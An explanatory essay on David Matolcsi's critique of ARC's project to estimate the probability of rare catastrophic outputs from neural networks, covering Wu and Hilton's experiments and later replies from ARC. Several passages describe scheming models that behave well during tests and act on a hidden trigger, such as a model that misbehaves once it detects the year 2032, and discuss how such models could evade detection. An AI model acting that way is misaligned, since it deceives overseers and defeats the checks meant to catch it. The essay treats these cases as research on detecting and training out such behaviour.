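# David Matolcsi's critique of ARC's low probability estimation project

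## What is low probability estimation, and what had ARC achieved with it by 2025?

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a machine learning model will produce a kind of output so rare that running the model on random inputs would probably never produce it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded to do theoretical research on AI alignment, adopted the problem as one of two main applications for its work. David Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. Later in 2025 he published *Low Probability Estimation*, the third post in a sequence on the obstacles in ARC's agenda. He argued that the project had achieved little so far and might be attempting something impossible.

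By then Matolcsi worked at the European AI Office, and he wrote in a personal capacity. His criticism concerns only ARC's theory group, not ARC Evals, the separate evaluations group that became METR. In the first post of the sequence, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he explained that soon after joining ARC he had volunteered to write public accounts of its plans. He kept putting it off because he could not describe the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, the two people with the fullest view of them. He expected the posts to contain some serious misrepresentations. His description still seems broadly fair, since ARC recommended the sequence to readers who wanted to understand the objections to its research, and Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, replied that the posts described the plan well.

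### The estimation problem

A model M turns an input x into an output M(x), and a catastrophe detector C is a program that returns 1 if that output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from an input distribution D. This probability depends on D, since a model that never misbehaves on cooking questions may misbehave often on questions about hacking.

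*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a theoretical post ARC published in 2024, uses the running example of an AI engineering assistant that must never propose something like a doomsday device. For the sake of the example, ARC assumed that someone could build a detector with a reasonable chance of catching such proposals, though it conceded in an appendix that it did not know how. It also assumed that running the detector on every output of the finished model would take too much compute. Otherwise the detector could filter the outputs, and nobody would need an estimate.

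Matolcsi explains the difficulty by supposing there is only enough computing power to run the model and the detector on 10,000 inputs. If the true probability of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 per input, those runs will contain no catastrophe about 90 percent of the time. If it is 1 in a trillion, they will contain none almost every time. A test that finds no catastrophe therefore does little to tell the two cases apart, although over a billion uses the first would produce about 10,000 catastrophes and the second most likely none. ARC wanted estimates that could separate such cases, both to forecast how often a deployed model would fail and to give the training process a number to reduce.

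### Heuristic explanations and the presumption of independence

Sampling treats the model as a black box. ARC hoped to find structure inside the model that an algorithm could use to calculate the probability. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, which came out after Matolcsi's post, gives the simplest illustration. Suppose we inspect the detector and find that it returns 1 only when the output meets three conditions. Suppose we also inspect the model and the input distribution and find that the conditions are independent. If each condition holds on one input in a million, the probability that all three hold is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Finding such a case by random sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring each condition separately takes roughly a million runs, or 3 million in all. ARC had used the same arithmetic in 2024 for a detector that fires only when an output is extreme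 in 20 directions at once. If the probability is 1 in 100 for each direction, the product is 10⁻⁴⁰.

This shortcut depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. ARC calls this step the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated, and so multiplying their probabilities, until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC's paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) observed that such arguments often give reasonable numbers, although no formal framework exists for representing or checking them. The paper proposed a definition of what such a framework should do and left finding one as an open problem.

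Mathematicians use the presumption all the time. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), a Harvard thesis based largely on Gabriel Wu's work as a visiting researcher at ARC, gives the example of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/log N. If x being prime is independent of x + 2 being prime, there should be about N/(log N)² such pairs up to N. That figure grows without limit, which is one reason mathematicians strongly believed that there are infinitely many twin primes, although nobody had proved it when Wu wrote.

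Wu also gives an example where the presumption of independence fails. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells and 27 constraints (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes), and a random filling satisfies any one constraint with probability 9!/9⁹, a little under 1 in 1,000. Treating all 27 as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids in total, while the true number is about 7 × 10²¹. Starting from grids whose boxes are already valid raises the estimate to about 15,000, which is still far too low because it ignores the remaining correlations between rows and columns.

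A heuristic explanation, as ARC uses the term, is a formal account of why a neural network behaves as it does, including the connections that a first estimate misses. A hypothetical algorithm would use this explanation to produce the estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm as taking a mathematical expression and a formal argument about it, and returning a number. ARC expects that the explanation could be as large and as incomprehensible as the network. People don't need to understand it, whereas most interpretability research aims to help a person understand some part of the model. The explanation doesn't have to be a proof either, and the estimates often have no guaranteed bound on their error. ARC also had to allow for empirical regularities, such as "Obama" following "Barack", which a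 model learns from its data and which nothing inside the model explains.

ARC's 2024 post on tail risk sketched a first way of putting this into practice. If the detector is a neural network, the model and detector together form one longer network. An algorithm can start from the input distribution and fit a simple distribution, such as a multivariate normal, to the first layer's activations (the network's internal values). It uses that distribution to fit one to the second layer, and so on until it can estimate the probability that the final output is 1. ARC called this framework fundamentally flawed. One of its counterexamples is a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input that is "yes" half the time, and whose second layer computes the same function again and checks that the two answers match. They always do, but the distribution fitted to the first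 layer doesn't capture how the first answer depends on the input. The algorithm therefore treats the two answers as independent and estimates a 50 percent chance that they match.

### The language model experiment

Wu and Hilton (2024) tested a much simpler version of these ideas in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. It was ARC's first empirical paper, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, and was the project's state of the art when Matolcsi wrote his critique. Matolcsi had a small part in the work. ARC's accompanying post, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, credits him and George Robinson with intermediate theoretical contributions.

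Wu and Hilton studied a simplified version of the problem in which they could check the answers. Their models were transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, with one, two and four layers. Hilton said in an October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, that the models had roughly a million parameters, which is tiny. A transformer language model reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit, so the same input always led to the same output. Instead of asking how often a model would cause a catastrophe, they picked a random target token, such as "tree", and asked how often the model would output it.

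Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions. In each, every token position varies independently, which is a severe restriction. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, and another produces jumbled Python tokens that end in a colon. A third consists of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation, and a fourth strings together unrelated English words. For each distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

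They measured the true probabilities by running the models on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counting how often each target appeared. The rarest targets appeared only about four times, so their measured probabilities are rough. Each estimation method then had a compute budget equivalent to about 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536. In a random sample of that size, even the most common targets appear less than once on average.

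Squared error would barely distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, so Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. The loss is zero when the two agree, and an estimate that is off by a given factor gets the same loss at one in a billion as at one in a million. But an estimate of exactly zero gets an infinite loss, and the methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton passed each method's estimates x through a fitted curve, axᶜ + b, before scoring them. After that adjustment, naive sampling is about as good as always guessing the best single constant.

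### Two ways of searching, two ways of extrapolating

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which changes the input distribution to make the target common and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of an input under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the new one. The method draws inputs from q and gives each input that produces the target a weight of p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For example, an input that is a thousand times more likely under q than under p gets a weight of 1/1000. The average is still an unbiased estimate of the original probability. Choosing q is difficult because, as Hilton explained in the talk, a distribution that concentrates on a tiny subset of the inputs that produce the target leads to enormous weights and an erratic estimate.

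Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling adjusts the token probabilities at each input position separately. It computes the gradient of the target's logit, which gives a linear approximation of how much placing a given token in a given position would raise the logit. Averaging over many inputs gives every token in every position a score sᵢ. The method then multiplies the token's original probability by exp(sᵢ/T), where the temperature T controls how strongly the scores affect the probabilities, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Sampling is easy because each position has its own distribution, but the method cannot represent interactions between positions. For example, it cannot capture a case where the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same.

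Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling accounts for interactions by scoring the whole input at once. Its new distribution is proportional to p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T), where Mₜ(x) is the target's logit on input x. The method can't sample from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through the space of inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the proposal by a rule that makes the walk's long-run frequencies match the distribution. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that break a model's safeguards.

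The other pair of methods extrapolates from the model's activations. These methods run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a distribution to what they record, and calculate how much of it falls where the target would win. They never have to find an input that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference is the crude version. For each input it records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, fits a normal distribution to the gaps, and reads from the tail the probability that the gap closes. (In practice Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula for the tail.)

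Quadratic Logit Decomposition is the method that ARC's own ideas inspired, and it goes like this:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the vector of activations just before the final step that turns activations into logits.
2. Choose one direction in the space of activations that matters for the target. Wu and Hilton took the direction of the shortest vector that makes the model output the target, after rescaling the space so that its coordinates are uncorrelated.
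3. Split every recorded vector into a part a along that direction and a remainder b, in such a way that a and b are uncorrelated across the samples.
4. Presume that a and b are fully independent. Any a could then have occurred with any b, so n real samples yield n² synthetic ones.
5. Return the fraction of the synthetic samples in which the target has the highest logit.

With about 65,000 real samples, step 4 yields about 4 billion synthetic ones, roughly as many as the real inputs used to compute the ground truth. A sorting trick lets the method count the successes among the synthetic samples without checking each one. Step 4 is also the weak point, because two quantities can be uncorrelated on average and still depend on each other in the extremes, where rare outputs come from. Hilton recounted that the method grew out of a failed attempt to model the logits as a normal distribution, whose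 tails did not match the real ones. The method kept the split into two parts from that attempt.

### The result and two readings of it

Both importance sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. The Gaussian method barely beat the best constant guess, which is equivalent to naive sampling. Of the two importance sampling methods, the independent-token method did better on the smaller models and the Metropolis–Hastings method did better on the larger ones. ARC attributed this to larger models being less like linear functions and more sensitive to combinations of tokens. Scores also varied a lot between the eight distributions.

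Matolcsi counted this as one of only two results from the project. The other was a theorem in a toy setting. He does not explain the theorem in the post, and says only that the discussion section of its paper should make a reader very skeptical of any real applicability. In a footnote, he says he feels free to be negative about the paper because he believes he did more work on it than anyone else.

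Matolcsi was friendlier about the language model experiment, calling the paper cool and its methods interesting, but he insisted that it was a negative result for ARC's approach. When a reader took the result as encouraging, he replied that first experiments could not rule out ARC's approach and certainly should not count in its favor.

ARC had already admitted in its 2024 post on tail risk that its experiments had not surpassed importance sampling, and it reported the same ranking in an October 2024 overview of its research. But Wu and Hilton disputed whether the ranking would hold in the cases that matter. Importance sampling has to find at least one input that triggers the rare event, which is sometimes infeasible. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but treating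 the output as random gives an estimate of that hash's probability, about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. An extrapolation method could in principle make that kind of estimate. It might also offer a new way to train rare behavior out of a model, whereas training on inputs found by importance sampling is essentially the adversarial training that developers already do.

The experiment hardly tested this argument. A gradient-guided search could find its rare events with 65,000 runs, so search was bound to do well. The experiment also only weakly tested ARC's larger idea, because Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses only the last hidden layer, and Hilton said in the talk that the methods ARC hoped for would make far more use of the earlier layers. Other features of the setup favored ARC's side. Wu and Hilton did not try more advanced sampling methods such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which might have widened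 the gap. Single tokens are also an easy target, since a developer who feared one particular token could block it with a filter, while the behavior that people worry about unfolds over long stretches of text or through actions in the world. Matolcsi's reading seems right on the evidence of the time, because a presumption of independence had beaten blind sampling but had not beaten a search in any experiment.

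ARC's approach had one success by then, on a different task. In the March 2025 thesis, Wu used a related estimator to train a small recurrent network on a toy algorithmic problem. The estimator calculated the network's accuracy from its structure, and training on that estimate often gave better accuracy than training on the standard loss. Wu called it the first compelling empirical case of such estimators outperforming traditional methods. However, the task did not involve estimating the probability of a rare event, and ordinary sampling can easily measure accuracy on a toy problem.

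## Can the probability of a rare failure be worked out from inside a model?

Matolcsi's doubts went beyond one disappointing experiment. In *Low Probability Estimation* he wrote that his biggest worry was whether estimates of this kind could work at all. How often a model fails depends partly on facts outside the model, and even questions about the model alone look too complicated to answer. ARC's fallback position was that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge, but Matolcsi could not work out what that meant.

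ARC does not appear to have published a reply to that post. Its researchers did comment on the first post of the sequence, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which raises similar doubts about explaining neural networks in general. Hilton commented in 2025, and Christiano in 2026, after returning to ARC as its executive director. Their comments discuss many of the same issues, but neither was responding to the examples below.

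### Correlations that lie in the world

Suppose ARC's tools show that a model behaves catastrophically whenever a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. (In practice an algorithm would find the properties, and they would not have such simple names.) Suppose also that each property appears in only two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Matolcsi asks how often we should expect all three together.

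If the properties are independent, the probability of failure is (2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹², or one prompt in 125 billion. If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one prompt in 5,000, which is 25 million times higher. Over a billion prompts, the failure would probably never happen at the first rate, but would happen about 200,000 times at the second.

The sample would reveal a perfect correlation, because the same two prompts would have all three properties, but it could easily miss a weaker one. If one in a hundred extremely untrue prompts also had the other two properties, the true probability of all three would be two in a million, which is 250,000 times the estimate that assumes independence. A sample of 10,000 would still have a 98 percent chance of containing no such prompt. Studying the model more closely may not help either, since the correlation comes from the people who write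 the prompts.

According to Matolcsi, ARC thought nobody could expect a better estimate. If the model's weights encode the link between unkindness and untruth, the heuristic explanation should capture it. If they don't, the estimate doesn't need to reflect it either. Matolcsi called this reasonable but thought it gave up most of the everyday value of the estimates. He was thinking of outbursts like those of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that turned hostile towards some users in 2023. A model probably contains no information about how often its users will set off such an outburst. That may not matter in a chatbot if the outbursts are too rare for testers to find, but it might in a system that runs critical infrastructure or an autonomous military unit.

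Hilton eventually conceded the general point. He first responded that ARC's best case did not rest on any single application. If ARC could build a formal framework for heuristic arguments that convincingly applied to neural networks, he expected it to be useful for something. He also listed empirical regularities among the objections he considered most serious, along with the risk that small estimates would get lost in noise during training. Matolcsi replied that even the framework would have to deal with regularities. After discussing it with others, Hilton agreed that no realistic alignment application could avoid them, if only because any model that poses a realistic alignment problem will have learned from real data. He still thought ARC should solve the purely formal problems first, because regularities would be easier to think about once ARC had a working notion of an explanation, but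 he now saw value in working on both in parallel to some extent.

The only exception Hilton could offer was estimating a low probability when both the input distribution and the catastrophe are formally defined, and he did not find it compelling. Other commenters in the discussion considered using a generative network driven by random numbers in place of real users, and a neural network to detect catastrophes, which would make the probability of catastrophe a purely mathematical quantity. They agreed that this moves the problem to the generative network, because that network has to learn from real data and an explanation would have to account for what it learned.

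ARC's later answer is to treat the model and its data differently. ARC's Mike Winer explains it in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview written from his own point of view. By then ARC was looking for mechanistic estimates, which it deduces from a model's structure without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Winer applies this restriction only to the model, because nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice. Gradient descent has heavily optimized the model's parameters to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, but nothing has optimized nature's parameters, such as these frequencies, in that way. We can therefore learn about nature by sampling, as long as we analyze the model mechanistically.

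Winer's simplest example has an input x drawn from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. The goal is to estimate the average of some function f(x) from T samples of x. One method runs f on every sample and averages the results. The other uses the samples only to estimate the mean of x, then calculates the average of f from that estimate and the structure of f. For large T, the expected squared error is Var(f)/T for the first method and about ρ² · Var(f)/T for the second, where ρ is the correlation between x and f(x). Since ρ² is at most 1, the second method is at least as accurate.

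The gain can be very large for rare events. Let f be 1 when x lies more than six standard deviations above its mean, which happens about once in a billion draws, and 0 otherwise. Ten thousand samples will almost certainly contain no such draw, but they determine the mean to within about a hundredth of a standard deviation, which is enough to estimate the probability with a typical error of 6 percent.

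This accuracy depends on x having a normal distribution. Suppose instead that one input in a thousand comes from a second source with the same mean and three times the spread. The event then happens about once in 44,000 draws, so the estimate is too low by a factor of about 23,000. Only about ten of the 10,000 samples would come from the second source, and most of those would look ordinary. Winer accepts that the method probably needs some prior assumption about the input distribution, and he suggests more flexible ones, such as a normal distribution passed through a generative diffusion model with random parameters. But any such assumption has to fill in what the samples don't show, including the correlation between Matolcsi's three properties.

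Winer's distinction explains why an estimator may use data at all, and it loosens one of Matolcsi's constraints. His limit of 10,000 applied to runs of the model, but a developer may hold billions of prompts that it could study with less computation than a full run takes. That would be enough to measure many correlations that a small sample can't, though not all of them, particularly if checking a prompt for one of the unnamed properties means running a large part of the model. Winer says that ARC has spent "very little time" thinking concretely about real data, but he thinks the subject has gone from a problem ARC didn't know how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions that it hasn't got around to. For now, Matolcsi's objection stands for correlations that are too rare to measure and that the model never learned.

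### The ten-word question

Matolcsi also proposed a question that a useful estimator would eventually have to answer: if ChatGPT is prompted with ten words chosen independently and uniformly at random from an English dictionary, what is the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you"? He thought this was clearly impossible to estimate reliably, because the reply could turn into a story with that ending in so many different and unlikely ways.

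The computation is difficult even though the ten words in each prompt are chosen independently. A dictionary of 100,000 words gives 10⁵⁰ possible prompts, and a chatbot that picks its words partly at random can answer each of them in many ways. Wu and Hilton's methods dealt with only one predicted token, whereas in Matolcsi's question each word of the reply becomes part of the input for the next. The estimator therefore has to account for how the words depend on one another over a hundred steps or more.

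The probability of a rare failure is a sum over the vast number of ways it can happen, so multiplying a few small probabilities won't give it either. Leaving out a large class of these ways makes the estimate too low. If a few of them account for most of the total, a search might find them, but if the total is spread thinly over millions, the estimator needs a way to add them up without listing them.

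In 2025 ARC could have avoided part of this problem by treating some of the model's behavior as an empirical regularity, but Christiano ruled this out in a 2026 comment. He wrote that ARC used to expect to have to accept some logical facts as regularities, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. He found this scary, because if the value of a queen could be a brute fact, so could "the model tells the truth". ARC now holds that it should explain everything in a purely computational system, and that regularities arise only when the data come from an unknown distribution. For example, it should be possible to work out mechanistically that a chess model is 96.2 percent less likely to beat a given opponent after losing its queen, and to do so more accurately than by playing a set of games.

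By this standard, ARC must be able to answer the ten-word question, at least for a ChatGPT without web access. Christiano did not discuss that question, but his comment outlines how an estimator might deal with a huge number of unlikely routes. ARC now imagines a family of estimators, Gₘ(X|π), where X is the quantity to estimate, m is the computing budget and π is an explanation of the network. A random network has no structure to explain, so π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π of roughly the same size that is enough to answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need about n more bits of advice. π leaves out the endless unstructured details, and the estimator captures more of them as m grows.

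This also changes the reply to one of Matolcsi's main complaints in the first post, which he called capacity allocation. The older plan gave the search for explanations limited computing power, and ARC had no method to ensure that the search used it on the behavior that could hide deception. Christiano now thinks that explaining the computation requires no such method, because π has to capture all the structure the network has learned, whatever question comes up later. The new plan is cleaner than the old one and much more ambitious. Matolcsi thanked ARC for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond constructively.

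Whether such an estimator can exist depends on two bets that Christiano (2026) describes in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood essentially every surprising result they met, such as billiard balls gathering on one side of a table. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less likely than not. People have discovered and reliably explained thousands of mathematical phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now discovers far more complicated ones, and ARC hopes that gradient descent can also find their explanations.

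The history of mathematics gives only weak support for the second bet, because nobody has yet explained the behavior of a large neural network in this sense. Christiano acknowledges this. He can run GPT-5.6 on random math problems from a simple distribution and see that it solves most of them, but he can't predict the success rate by analyzing how the model works. That success rate is high and easy to measure, whereas the ten-word question concerns a similar black box and an event that may be too rare ever to observe. So Christiano has not shown that Matolcsi was wrong to call the question impossible to answer. But he has committed ARC to a claim that could fail, which is an improvement on 2025, when ARC could have attributed almost any failure to regularities.

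Matolcsi then makes the question harder by letting ChatGPT search the web while it writes. The probability now depends on what the model finds there, which can't be worked out from its weights. Christiano's comment is about outside tools in general. He says that explaining why a model does well on a task will require facts about its environment, such as that a calculator gives accurate results. ARC would represent such facts with flexible machine-learned models trained to predict various intermediate quantities. Christiano admits that this part of the plan has received less attention, and that here ARC does have to choose which facts to learn. *Returning to ARC* lists the separation of "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery" among ARC's most ambitious goals. The plan seems workable for a calculator, which behaves in the same simple way every time. It seems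 less workable for the web, because the estimate could depend on a handful of strange pages that there is no reason to expect the learned model to represent.

### Knowing "as well as the model does"

When Matolcsi raised problems like these at ARC, people usually replied that the estimates didn't need to be precise in an absolute sense. To avoid catastrophe, ARC only needed to know the probabilities "as well as the model does", which might not be very hard. This idea makes most sense for a scheming model, which behaves well while it waits for an opportunity to pursue other goals. If the model is waiting for a signal to act, it presumably expects the signal to come at some point, and an estimator that shared this expectation could warn of the danger in advance.

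Matolcsi found two possible meanings in the phrase. In the first, a model's knowledge consists of the probabilities that training has embedded in it because they help it perform. People at ARC spoke of "what SGD knows", where SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Matolcsi explains this reading in a paragraph, then retracts it and admits that he was only repeating half-remembered words. He had tried very hard to understand the concept while at ARC, but he still couldn't explain what SGD "knows" about the chance that a 100-word reply ends with "I want to kill you".

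In the comments under the first post, one defender of the plan compared the search for explanations to ordinary training. Simply by lowering the loss, training leads a model to memorize that "Obama" follows "Barack" but to treat falling apples and falling pears as instances of something more general. The defender suggested that with the right loss function, a search for explanations might sort facts in the same way. It would then not treat deception as a brute fact, since a model that deceives does so intentionally. Matolcsi was still unconvinced, because ordinary training only has to capture what helps the model perform. The search for explanations would also have to reliably explain scheming, even where that is irrelevant to performance, without wasting effort on everything else that is irrelevant.

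Christiano's 2026 comment comes closer to a definition. A model learns about its environment by minimizing its loss, so if ARC learns enough about the environment to predict that loss, it should capture at least everything the model could have learned. ARC would prefer the simplest facts about the data from which the model's performance follows. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact that takes up a tiny part of the model. "The model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would not accept it as a fact about the data and would have to derive it from the model's workings.

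This answers the first post's worry that ARC would have to draw an arbitrary line between facts that need an explanation and facts that don't. It also makes the first reading of "what the model knows" much less mysterious, although ARC has not tested the proposal. But it helps little with the untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts. A coincidence that occurs twice in a million prompts barely affects the average loss, so there is little pressure for either the model or ARC's account of the data to capture it. Unless more common examples reveal the connection, a preference for simple facts would favor treating the three properties as independent, which again gives the estimate of 8 × 10⁻¹².

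On the second reading, the phrase refers to what a scheming model believes. While it plans, the model has some explicit or implicit probability that its signal will appear, and Matolcsi agreed that it would be great to extract that number. But he saw no real difference between this and finding out what color the model believes a ball to be when it won't reveal it. That is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which ARC had posed years earlier. The problem is how to train an AI system to report what it actually believes rather than what it predicts a human would think. ARC's standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The cameras may show the diamond in place because it is there or because someone has tampered with them, and the AI may have the information to tell which.

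ARC had hoped that low probability estimation would help to solve this problem, but the plan is circular if the estimates first require someone to read the model's beliefs. Matolcsi also thought that ARC was looking for those beliefs in the wrong place. Its methods carry probability distributions over many inputs through the network, whereas the scheming model's belief exists in the single run where it is planning.

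In comments under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests a way to avoid reading a model's beliefs. A reader asked how an explanation that no human can understand could reveal that a chess program had decided to play badly. Christiano answered that we could ask how likely the program is to win a given game. The estimate would be lower in games where it isn't trying, because the explanation has to include the mechanism by which trying leads to wins, even though the word "trying" would never appear in the system's output. To detect an attempted takeover, we could estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if we investigated the incident. That probability should jump when the model starts trying to take over.

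This is a good answer to the claim that an estimator has to extract a belief. The estimator only has to calculate what the model's internal processes will lead to, whatever output the model would give if asked about them. The answer works best when the model has already received the relevant input. To forecast a takeover before deployment, the estimator must also know how often the triggering signal will appear, which is again a fact about the world. ARC could learn this frequency from data if the signal is common enough, or if the model learned its own expectation from the same data. If the model reached its expectation by reasoning, the explanation would have to reproduce that reasoning.

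Christiano also makes an exception for a takeover that humans would not notice even if they investigated. We could ask instead what an investigation would find if we first shut down all the AI systems and chose the most damning moment to look. He thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants, but calls the approach "far from bulletproof". ARC would eventually have to refer to the causes of people's observations as well as the observations themselves, for example by defining the diamond as whatever produces certain regularities in the camera images. Christiano has ideas about why this should work but says they are far from complete. A takeover that leaves no visible trace is the vault problem on a larger scale, so in that case Matolcsi was right that low probability estimation leads back to eliciting latent knowledge.

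## Would training against the estimates make a model safe?

ARC also had a less demanding use for the estimates, in which a developer trains the model to make them smaller without treating them as forecasts of real-world behavior. As Matolcsi points out in *Low Probability Estimation*, the input distribution then no longer has to resemble what real users type. This makes his objection about correlations among real prompts much weaker.

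### Adversarial training on distributions

In ordinary adversarial training, a red team of people or programs looks for inputs that make a model cause a catastrophe, and the developer trains the model until those inputs no longer do. ARC worried in 2024 that users might come across failures the red team had missed, especially if they searched harder. A capable model might also behave well on purpose whenever it detected signs that it was in training.

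ARC's alternative treats the red team as a random process for producing inputs, which makes it an input distribution D. Even a red team that has never found a failing input has some probability of producing one, and an estimator could try to calculate it. ARC described the resulting scheme in 2025:

1. Build a catastrophe detector C, for example out of several copies of GPT-5 that carefully investigate each output.
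2. Adjust D to raise the estimated probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from D.
3. At the same time, adjust the model M to lower that estimate.

If D is a finite list of inputs, the estimate can be above zero only when the list already contains a failing input, so the scheme reduces to ordinary adversarial training. A broader distribution, such as a multivariate normal, can assign failing inputs a small probability before anyone has found one.

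Wu and Hilton's two kinds of method differ in the same way. Lowering an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, because only failing inputs contribute to the estimate. Activation extrapolation can produce an estimate without any failing inputs, and gradient descent can lower that estimate directly if it is a differentiable function of the model's parameters.

The simplest form of Gaussian Logit Difference, for example, measures how far the target token's logit falls short of the highest logit. If the average shortfall is five standard deviations, the method puts the target's probability at about 1 in 3.5 million. Training the model until the shortfall is six standard deviations would cut the estimate to 1 in a billion, even if nobody had ever seen the model output the token.

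ARC also argued that the estimates could be quite inaccurate and still expose a deceptive model. Catastrophic actions are so complex that a benign model would almost never take one by accident. A deceptive model would take one deliberately, so even one that was very good at recognizing tests would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. Suppose the deceptive model makes that mistake once in a trillion inputs and the benign model fails once in 10⁴⁰. An estimate wrong by a factor of a billion would still distinguish them.

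ARC applied the same reasoning to the AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The cameras might catch a skilled thief tampering with them only one time in a trillion. A developer who trains the AI against the estimated probability of detectable tampering might still get one that protects the cameras, even with no examples of sophisticated tampering to learn from.

Wu and Hilton proposed this kind of training but did not try it. In the closest experiment, Wu trained a small network on a calculated estimate of its accuracy, but this provides little evidence about rare failures.

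Matolcsi thought the idea could be promising. He expected a better form of adversarial training to be useful even if it could not put a limit on the risk. He endorsed empirical research on it with far simpler tools than ARC had in mind. He didn't name any, but latent adversarial training seems to fit. It searches for changes to a network's internal activations that cause bad outputs, then trains the network to resist them. ARC noted that this also works without finding a failing input, and compared it to sampling from the network's ordinary activations with Gaussian noise added. The altered activations may not correspond to any possible input, so some of the training may go into preventing failures that could never happen.

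### Finding the right distributions

Matolcsi's other worries were about ARC's more ambitious version. He thought it would be very hard to describe a complicated distribution in which every sample is a realistic input, and even harder to predict that a model might misbehave on that distribution without being able to identify a single input where it would.

Hilton's talk *Low Probability Estimation* uses the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Suppose the model checks ten independent details, such as headlines and prices, and each one fits 2032 in 1 percent of the red team's inputs. All ten will fit with probability 10⁻²⁰, so the red team will almost certainly never see the failure. But if an estimator identified the ten checks, the process that adjusts D could make each detail twice as common, which would raise the estimate about a thousandfold,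 and then continue in that direction without anyone guessing the trigger in advance. This partly answers Matolcsi, but only if the estimator is reliable at probabilities too small to check by sampling.

One of ARC's two rough ideas for where to start was to add noise to the training data until the distribution is broad enough to include catastrophic inputs. In the limit this gives the uniform distribution, which includes every possible input but makes each one extremely unlikely. With the 48,262-token vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models, any particular string of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁸. Wu and Hilton add that a very wide distribution requires a very strict definition of catastrophe, or harmless models would meet it by accident.

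The other idea was to use the red team's own methods, such as an AI system that rewrites training inputs. Any program that turns random noise into prompts defines a distribution, so nobody has to write one by hand. This answers the first half of Matolcsi's worry well, but the estimator would have to analyze both the model and the program that generates the prompts. The prompts would also have to stay realistic while the attacker adjusted that program to raise the estimate.

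### Errors that training can exploit

Matolcsi also warned that the estimates would have to be very reliable, because training against them could otherwise lead to dangerous Goodharting, which means optimizing a measure until it no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. In the Gaussian example, a developer wants the estimate to fall because the failure has become less likely. But the estimate would also fall, from 1 in 3.5 million to 1 in a billion, if the standard deviation of the model's logits on ordinary inputs merely shrank by a sixth. A rare trigger that never appeared in the sample could still cause the failure every time. The model would not have to be scheming for this to happen, since gradient descent makes whatever changes lower the estimate.

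ARC discussed a related problem in 2024. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular logical formula, made up of 100 clauses that each involve three variables. A random input satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8, so if we treat the clauses as independent, it satisfies all of them with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 630,000. That is a reasonable estimate if the formula is random, but it could be far too low if training has selected a formula that is easy to satisfy.

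ARC answered that the training process has the information needed to correct the estimate, because it selected the formula. ARC hoped to run a second process alongside training. This process would start by treating the model as random, then take account of all the information that went into producing it. ARC's Mike Winer gave another reason for this plan in 2026. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were that obscure, studying the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to record each new structure as training adds it.

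This addresses Matolcsi's worry directly, because the estimator would have information about how training against the estimates changed the model. But ARC still has to turn that information into advice the estimator can use, and Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial example of this.

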